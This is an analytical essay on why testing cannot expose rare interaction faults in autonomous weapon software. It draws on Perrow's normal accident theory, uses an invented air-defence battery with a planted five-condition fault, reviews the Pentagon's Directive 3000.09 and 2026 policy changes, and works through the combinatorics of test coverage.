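# Why testing cannot reveal rare interactions in complex weapon software

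## How weapon software fails through interactions

Normal accident theory explains why complicated technical systems sometimes fail even though nobody who built or ran them did anything seriously wrong. The organisational theorist Charles Perrow developed it after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The theory is relevant to weapons because modern weapons run on software, which in some of them can select and engage targets by itself once an operator has activated it. A military tests such a weapon before fielding it, and someone must then judge whether the tests support the claim that it will rarely cause an unintended engagement, meaning the use of force against a person or object that the commander or operator did not intend to target. If Perrow is right, the dangerous cases are combinations of conditions, and there are too many combinations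 for anyone to list, let alone test.

### Perrow's argument

The argument starts from the premise that nothing people build is perfect. In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry that condenses the theory, Perrow lists what can go wrong: the design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and environment. Designers know this, so they add backups, buffers and alarms, which catch most single failures. But two or more failures, even small ones, can happen together and affect each other in a way the designers did not foresee. Then the safeguards may not work, and the operators may not understand what is happening.

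In *Normal Accidents*, first published in 1984, Perrow (1999) calls this tendency interactive complexity, the property of a system whose parts can affect one another in unplanned sequences that operators cannot readily see or understand. In one of his examples, a tanker on the Mississippi grazed a submerged wreck, and the gash happened to open where a cargo tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, leaked past a shaft into the engine room, evaporated there and exploded. Nobody had designed a connection between the cargo and the engine, but they were close enough together for the oil to get from one to the other.

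The other half of the theory is tight coupling, in which one event leads to the next too quickly or too directly for anyone to intervene. Perrow's signs of it include processes that cannot wait, steps in a fixed order, little slack, and backups that designers must build in beforehand. The last of these matters most for testing. People on the spot can often make up for what the designer of a loosely coupled system overlooked, but in a tightly coupled system they have no time to do so. The only defences against an unforeseen combination of events are then those designed for other combinations.

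Three Mile Island had both properties. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), the defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts how moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve on their line closed, and a repair tag hung over the indicator that would have shown it. Thirteen seconds into the accident, pressure had risen, a relief valve had opened as it should and then stuck open, and its indicator light had failed. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and twenty minutes. Perrow counts four failures. Three had happened before, and the plant's staff could easily have handled any of the four alone.

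Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because the potential for them is built into the system, though he thinks they are rare. He also insists that planned, visible interactions vastly outnumber unplanned, hidden ones even in the most complex systems. Nearly every test will therefore exercise the planned interactions and pass, whether or not the software contains a dangerous combination.

An engineer may foresee any particular combination of failures, but nobody foresees all of them or knows which of the foreseen ones will matter. Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) reports that an engineer at another utility had described the dynamics of the accident in a memo more than a year before it happened, and that operators at a plant in Ohio had made the same mistake in 1977 without serious consequences. The memo got lost in the files of a regulator that received some 2,000 reports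 of safety-related events a year. This evidence doesn't support Perrow's stronger claim that normal accidents "cannot be prevented", but the argument about testing requires only that nobody can foresee every combination or know which ones will matter.

### Component failures and interaction faults

A component failure happens when a part stops meeting its specification, such as when a pump seizes or a radar loses power. Testers are fairly good at finding these failures because they can run the part and watch it. An interaction fault is a defect that causes a failure only when two or more conditions hold together. A tester who varies one condition at a time and keeps the rest benign will not see the fault, no matter how many times they repeat the test.

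Perrow's accidents begin with small failures that combine, but an interaction fault can occur without any component failing. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) give the example of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a burst of spurious signals, which was normal and expected. The software treated the signals as a landing, as its engineers had been told to expect, and shut down the engines. The craft fell onto Mars even though its legs and engines worked and the software met its requirements.

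### From power plants to weapons

Scharre applied Perrow's argument to autonomous weapons, which he defines as weapons that select and engage targets on their own. He argues that such a weapon may be predictable and safe under most conditions, but that nobody can verify its behaviour under *all* conditions because there are too many possible interactions within the system and with its surroundings. Its operators therefore cannot be sure where the safe conditions end. He cites a 2015 report by the US Air Force's chief scientist, which also concluded that autonomy software has too many states, and combinations of states, to test exhaustively. The set of all distinct conditions that a system and its inputs can be in is usually called the state space.

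His neatest illustration involves the F-22 fighter. On the type's first deployment to the Pacific, eight of the aircraft crossed the international date line and all their onboard computers shut down. Everyone knew that the date line existed. No test had brought it together with the software. (Scharre's source is a retired general speaking on television, so the details may be rough.)

Scharre also gives figures for ordinary coding errors. Rigorous internal testing has in some cases reduced these to between 0.1 and 0.5 per thousand lines. At those rates, the F-35 fighter, which has over 20 million lines of code, would still contain roughly 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most would be harmless, and the estimate doesn't show how many would be interaction faults. Scharre notes that the space shuttle's programmers did reduce their errors to zero, but teams of engineers had only about 500,000 lines to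 check.

On this account, weapons are worse than nuclear plants because an enemy is looking for the combination that the designers missed, and because every copy of a weapon carries the same software, so a flaw in one is a flaw in all of them. Scharre treats the shooting down of two friendly aircraft by American Patriot air-defence batteries in 2003 as normal accidents. He recommends keeping a person in the loop, mainly to stop a second error rather than to prevent the first. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, casts more doubt on that remedy, citing aerospace research in which more automation left people struggling to work out what the machine was doing just when they had to intervene. If events move fast enough, the person in the loop becomes another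 part of the tightly coupled system.

### What the critics say

Researchers on "high-reliability organisations" argue that good organisations prevent the accidents that Perrow calls inevitable. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others studied organisations such as air traffic control and aircraft carrier crews, and found long safety records despite obvious hazards. They credited the organisations' technical expertise, attention to small problems and readiness to let the person on the spot decide. On a carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.

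In reply, Perrow points to the political scientist Scott Sagan, who tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the American nuclear forces and found the optimistic one inadequate. Leveson and colleagues, who do not generally side with Perrow, offer what seems a better reply. The organisations in these studies had almost complete technical knowledge of their work, and their technology changed slowly. In peacetime, a carrier crew can wave off an aircraft without losing anything important. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers decoupled it, with separate sectors and wide spacing between aircraft. A new autonomous weapon has none of these advantages. Its software is new and will keep changing, and holding fire is not a safe default when the object on the radar may be an incoming missile.

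Leveson and colleagues are equally critical of Perrow, who they say defines complexity and coupling loosely and then assigns whole industries to categories. His categories do not match the accident records. He puts nuclear weapons and aircraft in the dangerous corner of his chart, though no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident and airliners very seldom crash. He rates mining as fairly safe despite its terrible record. Perrow himself conceded in a footnote that he may have judged some systems complex because they had accidents, which makes the scheme partly circular. The critics prefer to examine the design of each system, since engineers can usually choose how much complexity and coupling to build in.

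This is a serious objection to the word "inevitable", but a much weaker one to the part of the theory that concerns testing. Leveson and colleagues say Perrow's basic argument about complexity "seems obvious and correct". They explain that complex systems are more likely to contain undetected design errors because nobody can thoroughly analyse or test them before use. Perrow accepts that designers can make systems simpler and looser, and recommends it. The two sides disagree about whether accidents are inevitable in some industries, but someone assessing a single weapon does not have to settle that question.

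They also argue that Perrow and the high-reliability school both confuse reliability with safety. Reliability is the probability that a component does what its specification requires, over time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. The lander crashed even though its parts were reliable. This criticism is correct, and it affects how to read test results. A battery that destroys 999 out of every 1,000 objects its software labels hostile is reliable, but its safety depends on whether those labels are correct.

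*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, a master's thesis by Williams (2021), summarises an attempt by Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile the two schools. They accept that accidents are inevitable over a long enough period but call this "immaterial for practical purposes", since the period may be far longer than the system will operate. This seems partly right for weapons, but a commander needs to know the accident rate, because one accident in ten thousand years of service is tolerable and one in a busy week is not. Scharre observes that designers often cannot predict the rate of such accidents accurately in advance. The objection therefore depends on evidence about the rate, which testing is supposed to supply.

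*Machine Failing*, a 2024 article in the Texas National Security Review, criticizes both schools for examining a system only once it is in the field, after developers and procurement officials have made most of the important choices. Its example is an earlier Patriot failure. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers. A timing error in the software grew during long continuous operation until the system could no longer track precisely. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to run the computer for so long without a restart. The article concludes that this was not a normal accident. That is fair, because the fault was already known, even though it arose from an interaction between software and use. The developers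 lacked a correct picture of how soldiers used the weapon.

### The terms of testing

Engineers use the term "operational profile" for how often each condition occurs in actual use. Even a long, careful test programme can reveal little about how the software will behave in use if it follows the wrong profile.

Verification and validation (V&V) are usually done together. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification fits the intended use. The Mars lander's software would have passed verification. The mistake was in the specification for the landing signals, so only validation could have caught it.

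In developmental testing, engineers look for defects and fix them while the system is being developed. In operational testing, military users try the system under realistic conditions to judge whether it works in its mission. According to *Machine Failing*, users in the usual American sequence give feedback only near the end, when design changes are slow and costly. Faults that appear only in realistic use therefore tend to be found late, if at all.

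A test oracle is the means of deciding whether the outcome of a test was correct. On a firing range, the oracle for an air-defence weapon can be simple, because the testers know which aircraft are friendly and any launch at one of them is wrong. But this oracle covers only the outcome. If a fault causes a wrongful launch only when five conditions coincide, and four of them occur in a trial, the weapon holds fire and the testers record a pass, just as they would if none of the conditions had occurred.

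### An invented air-defence battery

The example here is an invented air-defence battery, because nobody can cite a real weapon's undiscovered faults. It has a radar, a launcher, a data link to a command post, a unit that identifies friendly aircraft by their coded replies to its signal, and an autonomous engagement mode in which the software selects a target and fires without waiting for approval. Its developers describe its operating environment with 20 conditions, such as weather, terrain and target speed. Each condition can take four values, which makes more than a trillion combinations.

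The invented battery has one planted fault. It fires on a friendly aircraft only when these five conditions coincide:

| Condition (invented) | Its four values | Value the fault needs |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | none, light, moderate, heavy | heavy |
| Data link | full, delayed, degraded, lost | degraded |
| Radar tracks | separate, close, crossing, merged | merged |
| Identification signal | steady, weak, intermittent, absent | intermittent |
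| Time since restart | hours, a day, several days, long | long |

A failure can begin when a friendly fighter passes close to a hostile aircraft and the radar merges their tracks. When the aircraft separate, the software labels both hostile as a precaution until something clears one of them. A steady identification signal would clear the fighter at once, but the signal is intermittent, so the software tries to match the last stored reply to a track by time. Two internal clocks have drifted apart during a long run without a restart, so the match fails and the software discards the reply. The command post knows that the fighter is friendly, but its correction arrives too late over the degraded link. A few more radar sweeps would settle the question, but under heavy jamming the software skips them because the battery could miss its chance to fire if it waited. The battery then launches at the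 friendly fighter.

If any one of the five is missing, the battery holds fire. Some worse faults also prevent the launch. If the link fails completely or the identification signal disappears, the software detects the loss and hands the decision to the operator, but it treats a degraded link as a working one. A sensible engineer might have written each rule in the chain, and no component has failed. The launch comes a few seconds after the tracks separate, so the coupling is also tight.

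The five conditions are not independent. A large attack brings jamming and a crowded sky, the jamming degrades the link and the identification signal, and crews do not restart their computers during a battle. An analyst who multiplied the conditions' individual frequencies from the operational profile would therefore underestimate the probability that all five occur together.

A variant of the invented battery's fault needs a sixth condition, an identical battery close by. In this variant, the software tolerates the clock drift and finds the right reply unless the neighbouring battery is questioning the same fighter on the same schedule. The extra replies then push the right one out of memory. "Identical battery close by" is not among the 20 conditions, because the developers only ever had one battery and nobody thought of it. They could run all trillion combinations of the listed conditions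 on that battery, and the variant would never appear.

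## What the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive requires a programme to show

In the United States, a weapon like the invented battery would fall under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The Department of Defense published the first version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and the latest published version, a rewrite under the same title, in 2023. The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon much as Scharre does, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets that an operator has selected. The testing rules cover both.

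### The standard of proof

Paragraph 1.2.a(1) requires a programme to put its hardware and software through rigorous verification and validation, and through realistic developmental and operational testing. Together with training and doctrine, these measures must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will function as anticipated in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt to it. The weapon must also complete each engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from the operator. It must also be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

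In 2012 the drafters wrote that these measures "will ensure" such results. No test programme can ensure them for software with trillions of possible conditions, so "sufficient confidence" is more accurate. It is also easier to satisfy, because the directive does not specify how much confidence is sufficient.

The requirement to consider "adaptive adversaries" makes testing harder because enemies, unlike bad weather, can exploit a weapon's weaknesses. An enemy who learns that heavy jamming confuses a battery will jam heavily, so a combination that was rare in every exercise can become common within days of a war starting. The 2023 directive limits this requirement to "realistic and practicable countermeasures", so a programme need not prepare for an enemy with unlimited powers. That limit would not excuse the invented battery, because jamming and a crowded sky are enough to trigger its fault.

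The glossary of the 2023 directive defines failure as any inability to perform "as intended or designed", and lists causes including degraded communications, jamming, coding errors and unanticipated battlefield situations. An interaction fault therefore counts as a failure even if every component meets its specification. In the same entry, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", which it does not specify, while still meeting the mission. It does not mean removing all risk by never firing.

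### Who sets and judges the tests

The under secretary for research and engineering evaluates developmental testing and oversees its standards and metrics, with particular attention to unintended engagements. The 2023 directive, unlike the 2012 version, also requires the under secretary to oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. This wording suggests that someone at the Pentagon expected numerical thresholds, but the duty appears in a clause about research priorities and has no deadline.

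The military services run the tests, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the standards for realistic operational testing. For weapons under the office's oversight, the director also judges whether the testing gives sufficient confidence that the programme has minimised failures. A smaller programme may not face this outside judgement, but its weapon must still be tested, because Section 3 of the directive applies regardless of how the military buys the weapon or who oversees it.

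The directive leaves detailed guidance to several offices. The chief digital and AI officer, for example, issues guidance on testing the AI in these weapons. An assessor needs to read the current guidance alongside the directive, because any required figure would have to come from that guidance or from the programme's own requirements.

### Section 3 and the text it replaced

Section 3 is the part of the directive on testing. The table compares its main provisions, and the two related clauses above, with their 2012 counterparts. In these texts, an "operating state" is a variable or set of variables that reflects the system's status.

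| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Overall standard | Measures "will ensure" the result | Measures give "sufficient confidence" |
| Emergent behaviour | Analysis of unanticipated behaviour that results from complex operational environments | Analysis of unanticipated behaviour, whatever its source |
| Software after a change | A regression test, automated where feasible | Best available means and methods, with automated tools such as simulation where feasible |
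| New or revised operating states | Integrated testing of each | Tailored testing of each, as the test director directs |
| Minimum thresholds of risk and reliability | None mentioned | The research under secretary oversees setting them |

The clause on emergent behaviour is the most relevant to interaction faults. The 2012 version referred to behaviour caused by the effects of a complicated environment on a weapon. The 2023 version omits that qualifier, so it also seems to cover behaviour that arises entirely inside the software, such as the drift between the battery's two clocks. Neither version specifies a method of analysis, so a programme could meet the requirement with a thorough search for dangerous combinations or a few pages of discussion.

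A regression test repeats earlier tests after a change to check whether the change broke anything that used to work. The term does not appear in the 2023 text. This may not be much of a loss, because a regression test can only find damage in places that the old tests reached. Suppose the invented battery's first version always took the extra radar sweeps, and a later update let it skip them under heavy jamming. The update would complete the fault, but every old test would still pass unless one had already combined all five conditions. "Best available means" could include a wider search. But under the 2012 wording an assessor could demand regression tests specifically, whereas a programme can now argue that a simulation was the best means available.

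Section 3 also requires developmental and operational tests to show that any AI in the weapon is robust "according to design requirements". The Mars lander would have met that standard, because its software met its requirements. The realistic operational testing that the directive also demands might reveal a mistake in the requirements themselves.

Another clause requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's AI on new input data. The directive also requires proof, before an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval is fielded, that they can do this fast enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered in operations. This implies that tests will miss some unintended behaviour. The precaution is sensible, but each correction changes the software again and can create a new interaction.

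### Which weapons need senior approval

An autonomous weapon needs approval from three officials before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. At this second review, the officials verify that testing has assessed the weapon's reliability under realistic conditions, in a way "consistent with the potential consequences" of an unintended engagement. A missile battery should therefore face more demanding tests than a device that might jam the wrong radio. A modified weapon needs a new review only if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no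 longer covers them.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some electronic attack, against equipment;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend occupied bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target equipment;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again by targeting equipment.

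The invented battery would probably be exempt if it guarded an occupied base and an operator could override it. Its developers would still have to document why it was exempt, follow the ordinary acquisition process and meet Section 3, but the three senior officials would not have to check that they had met Section 3.

The exemption is odd in light of normal accident theory. A massed missile attack leaves almost no time to intervene, so the exempt defensive weapons are among the most tightly coupled that the directive covers. The Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 did this kind of job. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one *designed* to let an operator stop it, including after a failure, before it does unacceptable damage. The invented battery's operator would have only a few seconds to do that. An assessor should therefore ask for data on how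 often operators stop a wrongful launch in time, rather than accept an override as proof that they can.

For urgent military needs, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review. The waiver does not extend to Section 3.

### The update due in September 2026

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it and required annual reviews after that. The memorandum also gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, some of which may be classified.

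The new version must be consistent with a policy that requires agencies both to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to test AI rigorously. The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", but again gives no figure. This is a demanding standard for a weapon whose designers cannot list all the conditions it will meet.

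A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, arguing that a hurried revision that weakened safeguards risked friendly fire and civilian harm (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the Pentagon would prevent them if it compressed testing. The revised text did not yet exist, and NSPM-11 does not order any reduction in testing. Still, 90 days is a short time to work out how a change to the rules would affect weapons already in development.

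No revised directive appears to have been public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the milestones for a new headquarters for drones and other unmanned weapons, which do not include a revised directive. This is weak evidence, since the Pentagon could have finished a version without publishing it. For now, an assessor has to work from the 2023 text.

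Hegseth has meanwhile loosened the approval process for weapons that shoot down drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a memo he signed in September 2026 bars the services from repeating a safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. It also tells officials to grant interim approvals where testing points to low or manageable risk. (He issued a "corrected copy" in November, as Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported, so the details may have changed.)

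There is a reasonable case for these rules, because troops under drone attack are also in danger while they wait for approval. But the rules would work badly for the invented battery if it were used against drones. In the six-condition variant of its fault, the danger comes from an identical battery nearby. Nobody has altered either battery, so a service might see no material change and no reason to repeat the review.

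### The Coons-Reed bill

Three days after NSPM-11, Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, two senior Democrats on defence, tried to put the testing rules into law with the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026). The bill copies much of Section 3 and makes the test director responsible for it. It also brings back the verb used in 2012 by saying that the test director "shall ensure" that each covered weapon functions as anticipated. The research under secretary would verify a weapon before prototyping or formal development and again before fielding, and each verification would last three years. The directive sets no expiry date. Having one would force someone to re-examine old evidence, which is useful when software and enemies both change. However, a "substantially similar variant" would count as verified without its own review, even though changing one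 rule may be enough to cause an interaction fault.

Coons and Reed's bill exempts operator-supervised weapons that target equipment to intercept sudden or massed attacks, and it drops the directive's condition that the weapon be defending a base or a crewed platform. The bill also exempts these weapons from the policy that determines which systems the testing rules cover. As introduced, it would therefore give the test director no statutory duty to check a weapon like the invented battery, though Section 3 of the directive would still apply to that weapon. The bill's testing rules also contain no failure rate or confidence level.

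The Senate Armed Services Committee adopted most of the bill in June as part of its draft of the annual defence act. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the committee's text would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would give the main testing duty to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds. The House committee's version is less detailed and would mostly require the Pentagon to update the directive itself. The Senate committee sent its draft to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9 (Small Wars Journal, 2026), but the two chambers then had to agree on one text. *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (Legal 500, 2026) reports that they had not done so by 17 November, and that the coming change of control in Congress had made the outcome harder to predict.

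### Should the directive contain a number?

None of these texts gives a maximum failure rate, a confidence level or a measure of how much of the state space the tests must cover. This omission is reasonable because the directive applies to weapons as different as homing missiles, armed drones, ship defences and non-lethal jammers. A failure rate strict enough for a missile battery would be absurdly strict for a jammer. The unit would also differ, because a munition flies once, a battery makes thousands of decisions, and a drone may search for hours. The tolerable risk also depends on what happens if the weapon holds fire. A fixed figure could also have become outdated in the more than ten years between the two versions of the directive.

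The directive lets a programme call almost any amount of testing sufficient. A programme might run 200 trials without a wrongful launch and declare confidence in the weapon, though a weapon that went wrong once in every 100 engagement decisions would have a fair chance of the same record. A reviewer who objected could not point to any requirement the programme had failed to meet.

Some evidence suggests that Pentagon programmes follow loosely worded guidance unevenly. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's 300-odd AI projects. Four of the ten said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI. The sample was tiny and included early-stage projects and tools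 other than weapons, and the tenets come from a 2021 memo rather than the directive. The survey shows that officials do not reliably turn general principles into requirements, but not that any weapon was approved on weak evidence.

The argument for flexibility is convincing for a directive that covers hundreds of different systems, but much less so for a single programme, whose staff know what the weapon does, where it will operate and what harm a mistake would do. They can set a numerical pass mark before testing starts. If they don't, an assessor can't tell whether the tests succeeded.

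### A testable claim for the invented battery

The developers of the hypothetical battery claim with 95% confidence that it will cause fewer than one unintended engagement in 10,000 engagement decisions. The directive requires nothing so specific, so the developers have had to choose a meaning for each term it leaves open.

| Term in the directive | The invented programme's choice |
|---|---|
| Unintended engagement | Any launch at an aircraft or object that the commander did not intend to target, whether or not it hits |
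| Acceptable level | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 engagement decisions |
| Sufficient confidence | 95%, under a pass rule fixed before testing |
| Realistic operational environment | Conditions drawn from the operational profile of a large air attack |
| Adaptive adversary | Separate trials in which an opposing team chooses the jamming and tactics |
| Changes to the system | The claim covers one software version and lapses when the software changes |

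An engagement decision here is the software's final choice to fire or hold fire on one tracked object during one encounter. If the developers counted every radar sweep as a decision, a single airliner crossing the area could add hundreds of easy successes, and the battery would meet the target without being any safer.

For 95% confidence, the developers must choose a pass rule under which a battery would pass no more than 5% of the time if each decision had a 1 in 10,000 or greater chance of leading to an unintended engagement. If the rule allows no failures, this takes about 30,000 test decisions. Passing does not mean that the battery has a 95% chance of being safe enough, because that chance also depends on how likely it was to be safe enough before the tests.

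Suppose an army has 20 of these batteries, each making 50 engagement decisions a day in wartime, or 1,000 a day in total. If the error rate were at the claimed limit of 1 in 10,000, they would cause an unintended engagement every ten days on average. A commander who would accept only one a year would need a rate of 1 in 365,000.

The claim can also be true while the planted fault is still in the software. Suppose that the five conditions coincide in one decision out of every 50,000, that the battery fires on a friendly aircraft every time they do, and that it never errs otherwise. Its error rate is then a fifth of the permitted maximum. If a different enemy made the combination ten times as common, the rate would rise to 1 in 5,000, twice the maximum, without any change to the battery. The rate therefore holds only for the operational profile used to estimate it. The trials against an opposing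 team are meant to find combinations that an enemy could make common, but they cannot yield a comparable rate, because the team deliberately chooses its conditions.

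## Counting what would have to be tested

The most direct way to support the developers' claim about the invented battery would be to test the battery in every situation it could meet. Nobody does this with complex software, and fairly simple arithmetic shows why. The same arithmetic shows an assessor how much testers must assume to reduce the tests to a practical number.

### Conditions multiply

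Two conditions with four values each give 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, and a third raises the number to 64. In general, k conditions with v values each give v^k combinations. The battery has 20 conditions with four values each, so it has 4^20, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations. Testing them all at one a second would take about 35,000 years. A thousand computers running simulated tests in parallel, each at that rate, would need about 35 years, and one more condition with four values would raise that to about 140.

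Even this total is too low, because the developers grouped different conditions together. They divided target speed, which varies continuously, into four bands, and "heavy" jamming covers many different signals. A weapon that recognises targets in camera images has far more combinations to test, because every pixel is in effect another condition.

However, the total is a poor guide to how hard a particular fault is to find. The planted fault depends on only five of the 20 conditions, so it is present in 4^15 combinations (about 1.1 billion), or one in every 1,024. Testers who gave each value an equal chance would hit it about once in 1,024 tests. Testers who followed the operational profile would usually need many more tests, because the five conditions coincide in only one decision in 50,000. Covering arrays are test sets that take advantage of faults depending on only a few conditions,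 by including every combination of values for any small group of conditions. But the battery can also fail in ways that depend on things missing from the list of conditions, and these are harder to count.

### Order and timing multiply again

The battery's software runs several processes at once. One might update the radar tracks while another handles messages from the command post. The computer switches between them, so their steps can interleave in many orders. If two processes have 20 steps each, there are 40 positions in the sequence, and choosing which 20 belong to the first process fixes the whole order. The number of possible orders is

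C(40,20) = 40! / (20! × 20!) = 137,846,528,820,

or about 138 billion. If each order could occur under each combination of conditions, there would be about 1.5 × 10^23 cases. A third process of 20 steps would raise the number of orders alone to 60! / (20!)^3, about 5.8 × 10^26.

A smaller case shows how order can matter. Suppose two processes each add one to the battery's count of tracks by reading the old number and then writing the new one. The four steps can occur in C(4,2) = 6 orders. In two of these, one process finishes before the other starts, and the count correctly rises by two. In the other four, both processes read the old number before either writes, so the count rises by only one. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on the order in which the two processes' steps run.

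A tester can set the jamming to heavy, but the computer normally determines the order of the steps, and some orders are more likely than others. In *The Problem with Threads* (2006), the computer scientist Edward Lee pointed out that only a tiny share of the possible orders occurs in practice, because switching between processes takes considerable computing time. He feared that processors able to run more processes in parallel would expose so many hidden faults that computers would become "nearly unusable". That fear was too pessimistic, but his reasoning implies that installing a new processor in a weapon can expose an old fault even if nobody has changed the code.

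### History, versions and neighbours

Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, at the Institute for Defense Analyses, describe a "state-space explosion" in autonomous systems, in which the possible contents of a system's memory are multiplied by its possible inputs, missions and courses of action. If the battery's software stored one of four labels for each of the last ten tracks, its memory could hold 4^10 = 1,048,576 different histories. Most would not affect the next decision, but some might. The planted fault depends on a stored reply and on two clocks that have drifted apart, but the list of conditions represents all of this with only four values of "time since restart".

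Each test also takes longer when a fault depends on the system's history. Testers prefer to restart a system before each trial so that every trial starts from the same state. To test the battery after several days of running, they must either run it for that long or simulate that time accurately. Setting both clocks to the same late date is not enough, because it would remove the drift that causes the fault.

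Software versions multiply the total again. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that rapid configuration changes make it harder to generalise from particular tests. Different versions can also be in use at the same time. If each of an army's 20 batteries could run any of three versions, there would be 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, ways to assign them.

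Finally, the battery shares a network with other systems. Among n systems there are n(n−1)/2 pairs and 2^n − n − 1 groups of two or more.

| Systems on the network | Pairs | Groups of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 26 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,555 |
| 40 | 780 | about 1.1 trillion |

A programme could plausibly test 190 pairs, at least briefly, but not a million groups, and each new system roughly doubles the number of groups. Testing pairs might have revealed the six-condition variant of the battery's fault, because that variant needs only one identical neighbour.

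### What code coverage measures

Since engineers cannot run every case, they often measure how much of the code their tests have exercised. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains the usual measures for aviation software. A decision here is a logical test in the code, such as "if A or B", and A and B are its conditions. The tutorial's "decision coverage" is what many programmers call branch coverage.

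| Measure | What the tests must do | Fewest tests for "if A or B" | Fewest tests for a decision with 36 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Run every statement at least once | 1 | 1 |
| Branch coverage | Make every decision come out both true and false | 2 | 2 |
| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | Also show that each condition can affect the outcome independently | 3 | 37 |
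| Multiple condition coverage | Run every combination of conditions within each decision | 4 | about 69 billion |

At 100 tests a second, testing every combination of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years. Decisions that large are rare but do occur. Of roughly 20,000 logical expressions in five pieces of airborne equipment, about four-fifths had a single condition and two expressions had 36 or more. The aviation guidance of the time therefore required modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for the most critical software, as a compromise in which the number of tests grows in line with the number of conditions instead of doubling with each one. NASA's software handbook also allows MC/DC where running every combination is impractical.

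Even within one decision, MC/DC can still miss a fault that appears only when two conditions combine. Suppose a programmer should have written "A or B" but wrote "A or B but not both". MC/DC can be satisfied by three tests, in which only A is true, only B is true, and neither is true. Both versions give the same results on these tests because they differ only when A and B are both true. Hayhurst and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

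Faults spread across several decisions are even harder to catch with these measures. The pseudocode below, a simplified extract from the invented battery's software, runs after the battery has labelled a track hostile and discarded any identification reply, so three of the fault's five conditions are already met.

```
wait = 6                       (seconds, for extra radar sweeps)
if jamming is heavy:
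    wait = 2
if data link is degraded:
    use slow mode              (a correction takes 4 seconds, not 1)
report the target to the command post
pause for "wait" seconds
if a correction has arrived:
    hold fire
otherwise:
    fire
```

The invented test suite has three tests.

| Test | Jamming | Data link | Aircraft | Wait | Correction takes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heavy | full | friendly | 2 s | 1 s | holds fire, correctly |
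| 2 | none | degraded | friendly | 6 s | 4 s | holds fire, correctly |
| 3 | none | full | hostile | 6 s | none sent | fires, correctly |
| Not run | heavy | degraded | friendly | 2 s | 4 s | fires, wrongly |

Together, the three tests run every line and make all three decisions come out both ways. Each decision has only one condition, so the tests also achieve full MC/DC. All three tests pass, but the battery still fires on a friendly aircraft when heavy jamming and a degraded link occur together. The fault is that the battery waits two seconds for a correction that takes four, and no single decision compares those two times.

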